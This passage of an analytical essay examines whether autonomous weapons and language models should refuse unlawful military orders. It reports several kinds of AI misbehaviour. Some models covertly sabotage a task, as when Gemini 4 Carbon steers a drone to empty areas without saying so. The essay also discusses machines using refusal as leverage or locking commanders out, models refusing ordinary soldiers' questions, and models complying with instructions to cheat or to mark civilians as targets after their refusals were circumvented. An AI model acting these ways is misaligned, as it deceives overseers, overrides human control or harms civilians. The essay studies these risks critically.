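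They leave many questions open, including which laws an agent should follow and whether it may sometimes take a legal risk. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, still describe the technology only as "plausibly desirable". Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, examines whether existing law can accommodate a machine with duties but no personhood, and whether engineers can align a machine with the law.

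A ruler who controls the legislature could make his crimes legal, and a law-following weapon would then carry them out. The German rule, which lets soldiers refuse orders that violate human dignity, protects people better in that case. Still, someone seizing power usually has to break existing law first, and a weapon that refuses illegal orders would help then. Verification is the weaker point, because a government planning a coup can hardly be trusted to certify its own weapons. Courts, legislators or outside inspectors would have to do it while they still had the power to.

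### What refusal costs

A weapon's refusal to fire can also be lethal. If the munition does not strike and the launcher then kills 40 soldiers, the software's refusal has determined which people were in danger. Arkin prefers that weapons err on the side of not firing, which protects the people they would fire at but may endanger the people they defend. If a gun like the Phalanx refused to shoot at an incoming missile, the ship could be lost.

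Nobody can hold the machine accountable for wrongly refusing an order, either. Grimal and Pollard briefly consider disciplining an insubordinate robot. They note that stopping its leave or pay would probably not motivate it, and that the simple answer is to reprogram it.

The enemy would also learn what makes the weapon refuse. If it never fires near a clinic, the enemy will park launchers near clinics. Armies that obey the law already have this problem, but an enemy can't be sure how the next human officer will decide. It can test one machine repeatedly and expect every copy to behave the same way.

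People most readily object that refusal conflicts with human control. Whether it does depends on what the munition does after refusing. If it only declines the order, the commander can send an aircraft, a patrol or another munition, and people still decide whether to use force. If it also locks the commander out of the other weapons, or shoots at its own side to prevent a crime, it has taken that decision from them.

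At My Lai, Hugh Thompson told his crew to fire on American soldiers if they shot at the villagers. He was right, but he had seen the killing himself, and his judgement governed only one helicopter. A machine permitted to do the same would fire on innocent people if it mistakenly identified a massacre, and so might every copy of it.

Refusing an order can sometimes be a way of taking control. If every weapon an army owns runs the same software, a refusal amounts to a veto. A machine could also use refusal as leverage, by declining to defend a base until it got its way on something else. An army that wants machines that can refuse orders therefore needs to keep some forces that don't depend on them, which is expensive.

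### A test for refusing orders

Grimal and Pollard wrote the most detailed procedure for a machine that examines orders. They imagine a future AI that checks each order in stages, whether the order is for the machine itself or for a soldier it supervises:

1. It checks that the order is authentic.
2. It checks distinction, proportionality and precautions, and keeps checking as circumstances change.
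3. It compares the order with other treaties, the customs of war, military manuals and the rules of engagement.
4. If the order fails at any stage, the machine refuses. Otherwise it lets the order proceed, and if necessary goes on checking until the attack is over.

They had to choose between the American rule, under which a soldier refuses only clearly unlawful orders, and the broader German one. They found the American rule too weak, because a machine could check far more than whether an order is obviously criminal. They also rejected human dignity as a test, because it can't be quantified and war violates it anyway. They used the rules of engagement instead, which are often stricter than the law and whose writers can take dignity into account.

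One of their examples is an order to get information from captured territory "by any means necessary". The machine should ask what this means. If it can't ask, it should assume that the order covers only lawful means. It should refuse to torture anyone even if the national manual permits it, because treaties outrank manuals. They mention the George W. Bush administration's attempt to narrow the definition of torture. A machine built this way would have refused what government lawyers had approved, but the same government would have been in charge of building it.

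They compare the test to the system that stops an aircraft from stalling when the pilot makes a mistake. In a footnote they acknowledge that a faulty system of this kind led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 Max fleet in 2019, so the comparison also counts against the test. They also suggest that the test might have saved Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the American warship USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, by detecting the airliner's identification signal. That is plausible, but the British Tornado sent no such signal in 2003 because its transponder had failed, so the same check would have confirmed the mistake.

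Their wish for the machine to reject even lawful orders given out of revenge or fear is more doubtful. An angry officer can still order the right attack, and soldiers may die if a machine calls it off because of his tone.

The machine can refuse an order in three ways. In passive refusal, it tells the person who gave the order about the problem and lets them give a similar order again. In active refusal, it rejects the order immediately but will still accept similar ones. In preventative refusal, it also sets up safeguards to stop anyone from issuing such orders. This last option takes control of force away from the commander, and it seems a mistake to group it with the other two.

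### An order to launch, followed by silence

In Grimal and Pollard's hardest scenario, two nuclear powers are at war, and the president of one authorises a nuclear strike. The order reaches a submarine commander and a general in charge of other launch sites. Then all communications fail, so nobody can check whether the president has changed his mind or whether the order was genuine.

A machine that followed the American rule would probably allow the launch if the target was military and the order seemed reasonable. On the broadest reading of the German rule, it would almost always intervene. Under Grimal and Pollard's test, it would object if another weapon could achieve a similar result, or if it suspected that someone had altered the order or given it maliciously.

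For a suspect nuclear order, the 2009 paper proposes passive rather than preventative refusal, on the grounds that states would probably keep strategic decisions in human hands. The machine's objection would be a warning, like a "gut feeling", that the commander could heed or ignore.

Passive refusal, however, means going back to the person who gave the order, and in this scenario nobody can reach the president. The machine can only warn the submarine commander, who has trained for years to launch when told to. That warning is closer to advice than to refusal. The machine's role resembles Petrov's during the false missile alert, except that Petrov could still reach his superiors.

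A safer rule would be to hold a suspect launch until contact returned, since the submarine could still fire then and a missile cannot be recalled after launch. Nuclear states would be reluctant to accept this rule because they want enemies to believe that submarines will retaliate even after an attack has destroyed the government. An enemy that knew about the rule would also have a reason to cut communications first.

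Grimal and Pollard also note that one launch site might refuse an order while another obeys it. They would therefore place the check as high in the chain of command as possible, perhaps in the briefcase that the American president uses to authorise a launch, where it could stop a bad order before it reached any launch site. But if the check wrongly refused an order there, it would block every site.

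### Who may overrule the machine

Computer scientists have taken up the same problem for household robots and driverless taxis. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that a machine that always obeys may be unsafe, and that one that refuses must be able to justify itself. A justification has to show why the machine could not have decided otherwise, not just how it reached its decision.

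They then sort refusals by whether the user may overrule them. If a task is illegal, unethical or dangerous only to the user, the user can insist, provided they understand what they are doing and accept liability. A passenger rushing to hospital could make a taxi take an illegal U-turn. If the task endangers other people nearby, the user can't insist, because those people have not agreed to the risk.

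These rules suit a taxi but would work badly in a weapon. Almost every attack endangers people nearby, so the ban on overruling would make the weapon useless. Yet an officer could force it to commit a war crime by accepting liability, which would neither protect the people in the clinic nor make them any more willing to die. For weapons, the two rules should be reversed, so that people can order dangerous attacks that are lawful but nobody can order unlawful ones.

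Slavkovik and colleagues are more useful on when a machine should question an order. Questioning every order would be slow, so the machine could instead refuse anything on a fixed list, examine an order only when something about it crosses a threshold, or learn from experience which orders to examine. A fixed list is the easiest for a commander to predict, but a machine that learns might catch an order that would hit the clinic that moved last week. It might also refuse for reasons nobody anticipated, which is the problem Matthias described.

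### A conscientious objector that accepts being switched off

Anthropic has adopted a version of the distinction between declining and resisting for its Claude language models. In January 2026, the company published a constitution for its general-access models that explains how Claude should act and why, and it uses this document in training. Claude may disagree with the people it works for, including Anthropic, and may decline tasks it judges sufficiently wrong, as a conscientious objector would. It may not deceive or sabotage them, or resist when they try to shut it down or retrain it.

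When these aims conflict, Claude should generally give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, even over its other ethical judgements. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect. A model could have bad values, or be badly mistaken, without knowing it, and people need to be able to correct it. Declining a task is compatible with this because it leaves the people in charge free to switch the model off or find someone else. (The company's own refusal to allow some military uses, which led to its dispute with the Pentagon, is a separate matter.)

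The constitution also contains the coup argument. Anthropic observes that people who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to help them, and it wants Claude to refuse to help, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

These two commitments conflict. A weapon that followed the constitution would refuse to fire on the crowd and would then let its owners retrain it, perhaps into one that would fire. Anthropic limits this deference to legitimate oversight, but even if someone has stolen the model, Anthropic wants Claude to stop helping without fighting back. The refusal might therefore only delay a coup. That delay is still useful, because retraining takes time and skilled engineers, who can also refuse. The alternative is a weapon that resists retraining whenever it believes its owners are criminals, and nobody can correct it if it is wrong.

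### Nine right refusals and fifty wrong ones

How useful refusal is depends on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose commanders give 1,000 orders, of which 10 are unlawful. The machine refuses 90% of the unlawful orders and 5% of the lawful ones, which sounds quite accurate. It makes

0.90 × 10 = 9 right refusals and 0.05 × 990 = 49.5 wrong ones.

Only about 15% of the machine's refusals are right. It isn't especially inaccurate, but lawful orders outnumber unlawful ones 99 to 1, so it has many more chances to refuse wrongly. A commander who learns this from experience will start to overrule every refusal, including the nine correct ones, or ask for the feature to be switched off.

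Nine correct refusals could still prevent more harm than fifty wrong ones cause. If carrying out an unlawful order does harm H on average, and refusing a lawful one does harm C, refusal does more good than harm when 9H > 49.5C, or H > 5.5C. If a typical unlawful order would kill 12 civilians, refusal saves lives overall as long as each wrong refusal leads to fewer than about 2.2 deaths. That could easily be true of raids on supply depots, but is very unlikely for missile defence.

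The result depends heavily on who gives the orders. If only one order in 1,000 is unlawful, fewer than 2% of refusals are right. If a ruler has turned on his own people and half of his orders are unlawful, the same machine makes 450 right refusals and 25 wrong ones. Refusal is therefore most valuable against such a ruler, but he also has the most reason to remove it and would take care to make his orders look lawful.

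Engineers could reduce wrong refusals by having the machine refuse only orders to commit obvious crimes, the standard the law applies to soldiers. It might then catch just 4 of the 10 unlawful orders but wrongly refuse only one lawful order in 1,000, so four refusals in five would be right. It would carry out the other six unlawful orders. Many of these would probably be cases like the launcher beside the clinic, where the crime, if there is one, is harming civilians out of proportion to the military gain.

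### Refusing, asking or objecting

The machine doesn't have to choose between obeying and refusing. It could pause and ask a person to confirm the order, or carry out the order and record an objection. Suppose that when it pauses, the people who read its reasons cancel 6 of the 9 unlawful orders it has flagged, and also, by mistake, 5 of the 50 lawful ones. The results, rounded, would be:

| Response to a suspect order | Unlawful orders carried out | Lawful orders not carried out |
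|---|---|---|
| Refuse outright | 1 | 50 |
| Pause, and a person answers | 4 | 5 |
| Pause, no answer, hold fire | 1 | 50 |
| Pause, no answer, proceed | 10 | 0 |
| Comply and record an objection | 10 | 0 |

With a radio link, pausing looks best for most attacks. It stops most of the crimes while blocking a tenth as many lawful orders as refusing would, although it delays another 45. It also lets people focus on the targets that the machine flags. At 1,000 targets an hour, spending half an hour on each of the 59 or so flagged targets would occupy about 30 people instead of the 500 needed to review them all. The danger is that those people would stop looking at the remaining 941, one of which is unlawful.

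If the weapon pauses to question an order but has no communications link, nobody can answer, and its default setting determines whether it refuses or complies. Someone has to choose that default before launch. For a munition hunting a launcher, holding fire seems right in most cases, because the duty to call off a disproportionate attack still applies when the radio fails. A ship's gun facing an incoming missile should fire. An army could set the default separately for each mission and record who chose it, so that investigators could at least identify that person.

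A recorded objection can prevent deaths in a strike only if someone reads it beforehand, but it could be valuable evidence afterwards. After a strike like the one in Minab, an objection delivered to a named officer would show that the officer knew of the risk. But if 85% of the machine's objections are mistaken, the officer can say that ignoring them was reasonable. A loitering munition without a radio link also can't transmit its objection, so the record is destroyed when the munition hits its target.

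## How language models respond to harmful and military orders

A machine can object to an unlawful order only if it can tell that something is wrong with the order. Language models can often do this when asked about the law. In December 2025 the Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil, a chatbot built on Google's Gemini for military staff. According to Straight Arrow News' *The military's new AI says 'hypothetical' boat strike scenario 'unambiguously illegal'*, a user asked it about a commander who orders a second missile against two survivors clinging to a wrecked boat, as in the reported Caribbean strike. The chatbot called the order "unambiguously illegal" and said a service member would have to disobey it. An anonymous military source asked a similar question and got a similar answer.

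But the chatbot was only commenting on an order given to someone else. A model that can recite a rule may still break it when a user gives it a job, and armies have started giving models such jobs. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that language models have been used to identify and prioritise targets in Iran, and argues that the Pentagon has adopted them far faster than anyone can test them. Three studies since 2025 have measured what models do when they receive the instruction themselves.

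### Instructions to cheat

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models carry out dishonest instructions. It used a standard psychological task in which someone sees ten die rolls and reports each result, earning one cent for reporting a 1 and up to six cents for reporting a 6. In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for a human and for a machine to report the rolls for them. Some asked for honest reports, and others wrote things like "please cheat for the maximum". Another 975 people then acted as the human agents, and the researchers paid them a bonus for following their instructions.

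*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a research summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that people and GPT-4 both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. When told to cheat fully, 42% of the people complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4. The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax game, in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. In that game, 26% of the people and 61% of the GPT-4 agents complied with instructions to cheat fully.

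The gap in compliance between machines and people remained when Köbis and colleagues gave each the instructions meant for the other. The machines still complied and many of the people still refused, so the gap did not arise because people write differently to machines. Other models also mostly complied with requests for full cheating in the die-roll task. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time.

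The researchers then tested three added prohibitions: a general reminder that dishonesty is unfair, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and an explicit ban on misreporting rolls under any circumstances. They placed each one either in the developer's standing instructions or at the end of the user's instructions. The explicit ban at the end of the user's instructions worked best, cutting the odds of compliance by about 99% in the die-roll task and 94% in the tax game.

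Cutting the odds by that much still leaves some cheating. A model that complies 98% of the time has odds of 49 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.008, the study's average estimate for the die-roll task, gives about 0.4 to 1, or 28% compliance. The effect also varied between models. In the tax game, the task-specific reminder had no detectable effect when placed in the developer's instructions. The most effective prohibition was therefore one that named the exact misconduct, and it has the same weakness as a list of protected sites.

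A model that will misreport a die roll for a few cents might still refuse to help kill someone. The human figures are a poor guide to war too, because an agent who refused to cheat lost only a small bonus, whereas a soldier who refuses an order may face a court-martial. The four models are also old by now.

The study's findings about the people giving instructions may carry over better. When participants reported the die rolls themselves, 95% were honest. That fell to about 75% when they had to write explicit rules for a machine, and to about 15% when they only had to set a dial between accuracy and profit, which let them get the machine to cheat without explicitly telling it to.

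Calley's "You know what to do" was convenient in the same way. If a commander gives a capable machine their intent instead of a precise order, the machine can find a less harmful way to achieve the purpose, but the commander can also avoid saying what they are willing to have done. In a further experiment, participants who chose agents by their past reports preferred dishonest ones, and they picked fully dishonest machines more readily than fully dishonest people. An army that bought whichever model completed the most missions might make a similar choice without discussing it.

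### Ninety simulated crises

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated military crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. In each crisis, a single model played all six countries in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. Each turn, a country could choose up to three of 30 actions, including diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five of the strikes were on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps.

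Two of his four metrics, the civilian target rate and the dual-use target rate, are the average number of strikes per simulation on each type of target. Any strike on a civilian target breaks the rule of distinction, but a strike on a dual-use target may be lawful.

The other two metrics concern casualties. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a fixed number of expected civilian deaths, averaged from three real attacks on that kind of target. A bridge counts as 5 deaths, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. The mean casualty value is the average of these numbers over all the civilian and dual-use strikes a model chose. The maximum casualty value is the average, across simulations, of the highest number for any single strike in each simulation.

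The mean can make a more harmful model look better. A model that hits one railway station and nothing else scores 30, while a model that hits one hospital and nine bridges scores (210 + 9 × 5) ÷ 10 = 25.5, even though its strikes imply 255 deaths instead of 30. The maximum corrects for this, since the two models' maximum scores are 30 and 210. Both measures use values from Drinkall's table rather than any estimate by the model, so they reflect how much harm its choices imply, not whether it considered that harm.

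LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 1.50 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. LLaMA chose at least one civilian strike in two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in a sixth. LLaMA's rate was significantly higher than that of either other model, but in the average number of civilian strikes, only the gap between LLaMA and Gemini was statistically significant. All three models chose about 15 to 17 dual-use strikes per simulation.

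Picking at random from the menu would produce about 42 civilian strikes in up to 252 choices (six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns). By comparison, these figures show that the models avoided civilian targets most of the time, although an army could hardly accept even one deliberate strike on a hospital. Misidentification cannot explain the strikes on civilian targets, because the menu labeled each target.

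The mean casualty value rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The models may have accepted more harm as the war got more desperate, as a commander weighing harm against military advantage might, or they may have drifted as the record of earlier strikes grew longer. The scores are not enough to tell which. Drinkall acknowledges that he had no human players for comparison and that the menu of actions, half of them strikes, may have encouraged aggression.

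All three models have been replaced, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but Drinkall's argument about method is still relevant. He discusses a 2025 test in which Mavi and colleagues gave models unlawful targeting orders and counted how often they refused. He thinks such tests are useful but insufficient, because a model that refuses an openly illegal order may still make bad choices over a series of decisions when nobody has asked for anything illegal.

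### Marking targets in drone and satellite images

On 17 November 2026 Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates models, published *Frontier Models Have Few Guardrails Around Autonomous Weapons*, by Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov. It covers 14 current models from eight companies. According to IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed*, the researchers created a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine with soldiers, civilians, ambulances and military vehicles. They generated nearly 200 images of it from a drone camera's viewpoint and asked the models to mark military targets.

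In a separate test, each model had 32 attempts at finding military targets in real satellite photographs of Minab, the Iranian town where an American strike destroyed a primary school in February. The photographs dated from 2024 and 2025, long after a wall was built between the school and the neighbouring base. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, the researchers counted the school as marked if a model drew a box over the building or placed a point inside its outline.

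The table shows results under ordinary instructions, taken from NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* and the Albanian news site Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*.

| Model | Marked at least one target in drone images | Marked the Minab school |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 79% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78% | 31% |
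| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6% | 0% |

Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, marked at least one target in 73% of its responses to the drone images.

As NDTV notes, the drone column measures whether models agreed to pick targets, not whether the picks were accurate or lawful. The scenes contained soldiers and military vehicles, so a model that correctly marked a tank would count towards the figure. A high figure therefore shows willingness to help rather than a high error rate. That willingness is a failure by the standard of Anthropic's rules, which since October have barred customers from using Claude to build targeting software, but an army with a lawful target might consider it useful.

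Some of the models' targets were plainly wrong. According to NDTV, Claude Opus 5.5 marked ambulances and medics as targets, and in one scene it marked 14 civilians. Several models, including Anthropic's, also marked soldiers who were trying to surrender.

Claude Opus 5.5 marked the Minab school in 22 of 32 trials, twice the rate of any other company's model. Checking recent images, the obvious remedy for the real strike, therefore seems less reliable if a model does it. Repeating the check would not help much. If the runs were independent, an army that ran the model three times and followed the majority would mark the school about 77% of the time. The test does not show that Claude had any part in the real attack. No human analysts examined the same photographs, so the test also cannot show how much better a person would have done.

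The OpenAI models' zeros probably came more from declining to take part than from recognising a school. Under ordinary instructions, these models mostly refused to mark targets or returned an empty list, according to CNews' *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026). NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that refusals in the Vals tests were not robust, and that when the researchers got the three OpenAI models to cooperate, they marked the school in 9, 11 and 13 of 32 trials. A zero also doesn't show that a model would never mark the school, since one that would do so 9% of the time has about a 5% chance of never doing so in 32 attempts.

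Returning an empty list is also a dangerous way for a model to refuse to mark targets, because a commander could easily think the area is clear and send a convoy through. Arkin's governor shows the operator which rule blocked an attack, and a model that won't mark targets should at least make its refusal clear.

General-purpose models are still too slow to guide a drone in flight, and most drones carry too little computing power to run them. According to UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets*, the researchers are more immediately worried that someone will use these models to label large amounts of combat footage and then train smaller targeting systems on the labels. If ambulances are labeled as targets, a weapon trained on that footage may learn to attack them, and the people who launch it may not know.

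### After the model has seen the casualties

In the remaining Vals test, the models only had to report whether people were visible in a drone image. Whenever a model answered yes, the next image showed the same place after an air strike, with craters, scorched ground and people lying still. The instruction seemed harmless, so a rule against manifestly unlawful orders would not have applied. A model could find a reason to stop only by connecting its answers to the strikes.

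Albeu gives results for eight of the models over more than 30 rounds. Five continued to the end: Gemini 4 Carbon, Muse Wonder, Inkling 2 Small, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro. GPT-6 Astra stopped in round 7, GPT-6.1 Sol in round 9 and Claude Opus 5.5 in round 18. DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that a scene appeared to contain casualties, but it went on reporting. If that reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, the model could recognise the harm but gave it no weight, as when a munition calculates that the clinic's wall will collapse and strikes anyway.

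In one simulated run, Claude Opus 5.5 helped identify two small children and four adults who were civilians or surrendering soldiers. The simulation then showed explosives hitting them. According to NDTV, the model wrote that its answers seemed to be the last confirmation before strikes on people and that it would not continue. It also wrote, "I'm troubled that I didn't stop sooner".

This is better evidence of responding to consequences than anything in the two earlier studies, because the model had been cooperating and changed course after seeing the results. The remark about being troubled is much weaker evidence, since a model can produce an apology whether or not it understands what it did. The change also came late, as up to 17 simulated strikes could have followed the model's answers in the run that ended in round 18. A careful human analyst might have become suspicious after two or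 three, but the researchers did not test human analysts.

In a version of the test that let it steer the drone, Gemini 4 Carbon never openly refused, but after several rounds it began to fly only to places where there was nobody to report. This may have spared the simulated people, and it suggests that the model had connected its reports with the strikes. In a real operation, though, the commander would believe that the drone had searched the area. Soldiers could then walk into an ambush, and nobody would know to question or overrule the refusal. These risks show why it matters that Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to decline a task but not to sabotage it.

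### What the companies replied

Anthropic called the results "not acceptable" and said it was building more safeguards, some of which it had begun before Vals published. In a statement to Bloomberg, cited by NDTV, it said that the examples clearly broke its rules, that it bans users who do such things, and that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. It also pointed out that the tests assess image recognition, not Claude's performance in any real military operation.

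OpenAI said it prohibits using its public models for violence or unapproved national security purposes, and that it was developing further protection against misuse involving drones. Google said it had not designed its models for such uses, and that it bars autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. SpaceX's xAI and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg.

These replies are mostly about who may use the models. A company can ban a user only after noticing them, and no automatic filter blocked any of the researchers' requests. Anthropic had reason to expect this problem, because in September its *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reported that models could do some military and intelligence tasks that had previously required scarce experts. It cited a new classifier, a program that screens requests, as a necessary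 safeguard. The classifier, whatever it screens for, did not stop the researchers' requests.

The models' behaviour has also changed. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of its responses to the satellite images, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. Over roughly the same period, the figure for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%. Jaff and Ozerov link the rise in Claude's figure to the constitution that Anthropic adopted in January 2026, because it dropped an earlier emphasis on peacefulness. Anthropic did not directly answer questions about this.

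The timing fits, but much else changes from one model to the next, including how well it reads images and how readily it follows instructions in general. The comparison also doesn't show that Opus 4.5 was better at recognising a school, because a model that marks anything only 6% of the time can't mark the school more often than that, however badly it reads the photograph.

All of these results come from the public versions of the models. Vals had no access to the versions that companies adapt for governments, and its tests did not include the lawyers, commanders and other checks that come between a marked image and a strike.

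### What obeying or refusing can show

A test of whether a language model can tell lawful requests from unlawful ones needs to include both kinds. Suppose model A refuses 90% of unlawful requests and 80% of lawful ones, while model B refuses 60% of unlawful requests and only 2% of lawful ones. A test made up entirely of unlawful requests ranks A first, although A hardly distinguishes between the two kinds and B does so fairly well. Model A refuses most lawful requests, yet still helps with some unlawful ones. Researchers reported in 2026 that many models refuse ordinary questions from soldiers.

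In both cases, the model may be reacting to what the request resembles instead of what it would lead to. In the tax game that Köbis and colleagues ran, where cheating took money from the Red Cross, GPT-4 complied with fewer requests to cheat than in the die-roll task. The researchers suggest that this was because tax evasion is a familiar wrong that prompts more caution, not because the model was weighing the harm. People also complied less often in the tax game, and it is equally unclear whether they were weighing the harm.

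A model that stops after seeing casualties may be applying a fixed rule against helping with strikes, rather than weighing the casualties against anything. That might be a very good rule for a public chatbot, but people could die if a system meant to warn a hospital's guards of approaching gunmen followed it.

A better test would keep the wording of the order fixed and change only the facts. Suppose a model controls the munition and receives the order to destroy the launcher in three situations. In the first, the clinic is empty and the launcher has no missiles left. In the second, 12 people are in the clinic and the launcher still has no missiles. In the third, 12 people are in the clinic and the launcher is about to fire on a brigade.

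| How the model decides | Clinic empty, no missiles | 12 people, no missiles | 12 people, about to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every order | Strikes | Strikes | Strikes |
| Refuses anything violent | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Never strikes near civilians | Strikes | Refuses | Refuses |
| Weighs consequences | Strikes | Refuses | May strike |

The model that weighs consequences may consider the people in a clinic and still kill them, which is the most disturbing act here. Whether it should kill them depends on how much their lives count against the brigade's, and no test of the model can settle that. None of the three studies varied both the harm and the military advantage while keeping the order the same. Counting refusals of unlawful orders gives results only for the middle column, where the last three models all refuse.

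## What governments require of autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2026

American policy requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that people can weigh the consequences of using force, but does not require the weapons to do so themselves. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. Ashton Carter, then the deputy defense secretary, issued the directive in November 2012, and the Pentagon kept this requirement when it revised the directive in January 2023.

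Neither version specifies what level is appropriate, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for leaving this ambiguous. The vagueness is deliberate. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper in which US officials called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level differs between weapons and situations. Exercising human judgement means deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but does not require controlling it manually or choosing each target. The Congressional Research Service adds that, contrary to many news reports, US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

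Some flexibility makes sense because nobody could approve each shot from a ship's gun during a missile attack, while a person may have time to look when a munition is searching a town. But that flexibility leaves an official who thinks a weapon allows too little human judgement with no definite standard to cite.

### What the reviewers check

The Department of Defense requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before the military uses them. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as missiles. The munition that hunts for launchers would need both approvals.

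Before development, the reviewers check that the way the weapon selects targets, together with the plan for using it, "accounts for risks to non-targets, consistent with commander and operator intent". The people in the clinic are non-targets, so this is the closest the directive comes to requiring that consequences be weighed. But the reviewers could approve a munition that cannot detect a clinic if the plan is to use it in open desert. The directive requires commanders to use a weapon only in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval, so sending that munition into a town would break the policy, but the clinic's protection then depends on the commander knowing what the tests covered.

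Engineers must also reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". The directive gives no figure, but it explains that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. Simpson and Müller would at least want the risk compared with the harm that human soldiers do.

The directive sets no maximum duration or area for an attack and requires only that both match the commander's intentions. The order to search 4 square kilometres for two hours would comply, and an order to search 400 square kilometres for two days might too, although no commander could know much about what was in an area that large.

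The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report such waivers and to give notice within 30 days of changing the directive.

### The AI memo of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo under the name Department of War (2026), a second title the Pentagon adopted in September 2025. The memo mentions neither the directive nor human judgement, so it does not support the claim in Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that it "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. The Congressional Research Service still treated the directive as current policy on 26 March. In June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, which would make little sense if Hegseth had already abolished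 its central rule.

Human Rights Watch still had reason to worry. Hegseth told his staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not found in statute, and he listed testing and certification among the obstacles to remove. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not statute, so the board could arguably waive its testing rules without changing the sentence about human judgement, even though commanders need those tests to judge a weapon well.

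Trump's order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June to update the directive and required a review every year. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies, and asked how Hegseth would limit the risks if the update shortened testing or restricted commanders' use of judgement. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

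The military has already revised its doctrine on choosing targets. Bloomberg journalists read the April revision, which the Pentagon has not released, and reported on it in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carried by NDTV. The doctrine states that a human now initiates actions, and it anticipates a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" but gives no guidance on resolving them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

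Both statements could be accurate, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine describes a possible future. The change would still matter, because a person who initiates an attack can prevent it by doing nothing, while a person who monitors one has to notice a mistake and act in time. In 2003, the officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" could in principle have aborted the engagement that killed Nathan White.

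### Anthropic's two limits

The January memo also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into all contracts for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, refused those terms. It wanted to keep two contractual limits barring the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq (2026), the Pentagon insisted that once it acquires a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, without a private company dictating how.

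Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the limits. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Hegseth also told military contractors to cut all commercial ties with the company.

On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction against these measures, finding that Anthropic would probably win. On 27 August she ruled for the company on four of its five claims and called the designation "illegal and baseless". She found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it publicly and had given the company no chance to respond. The law the Pentagon relied on was meant for covert sabotage, yet Lin noted that the day after the designation was finalised,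 the official who wrote the supporting analysis emailed Amodei to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

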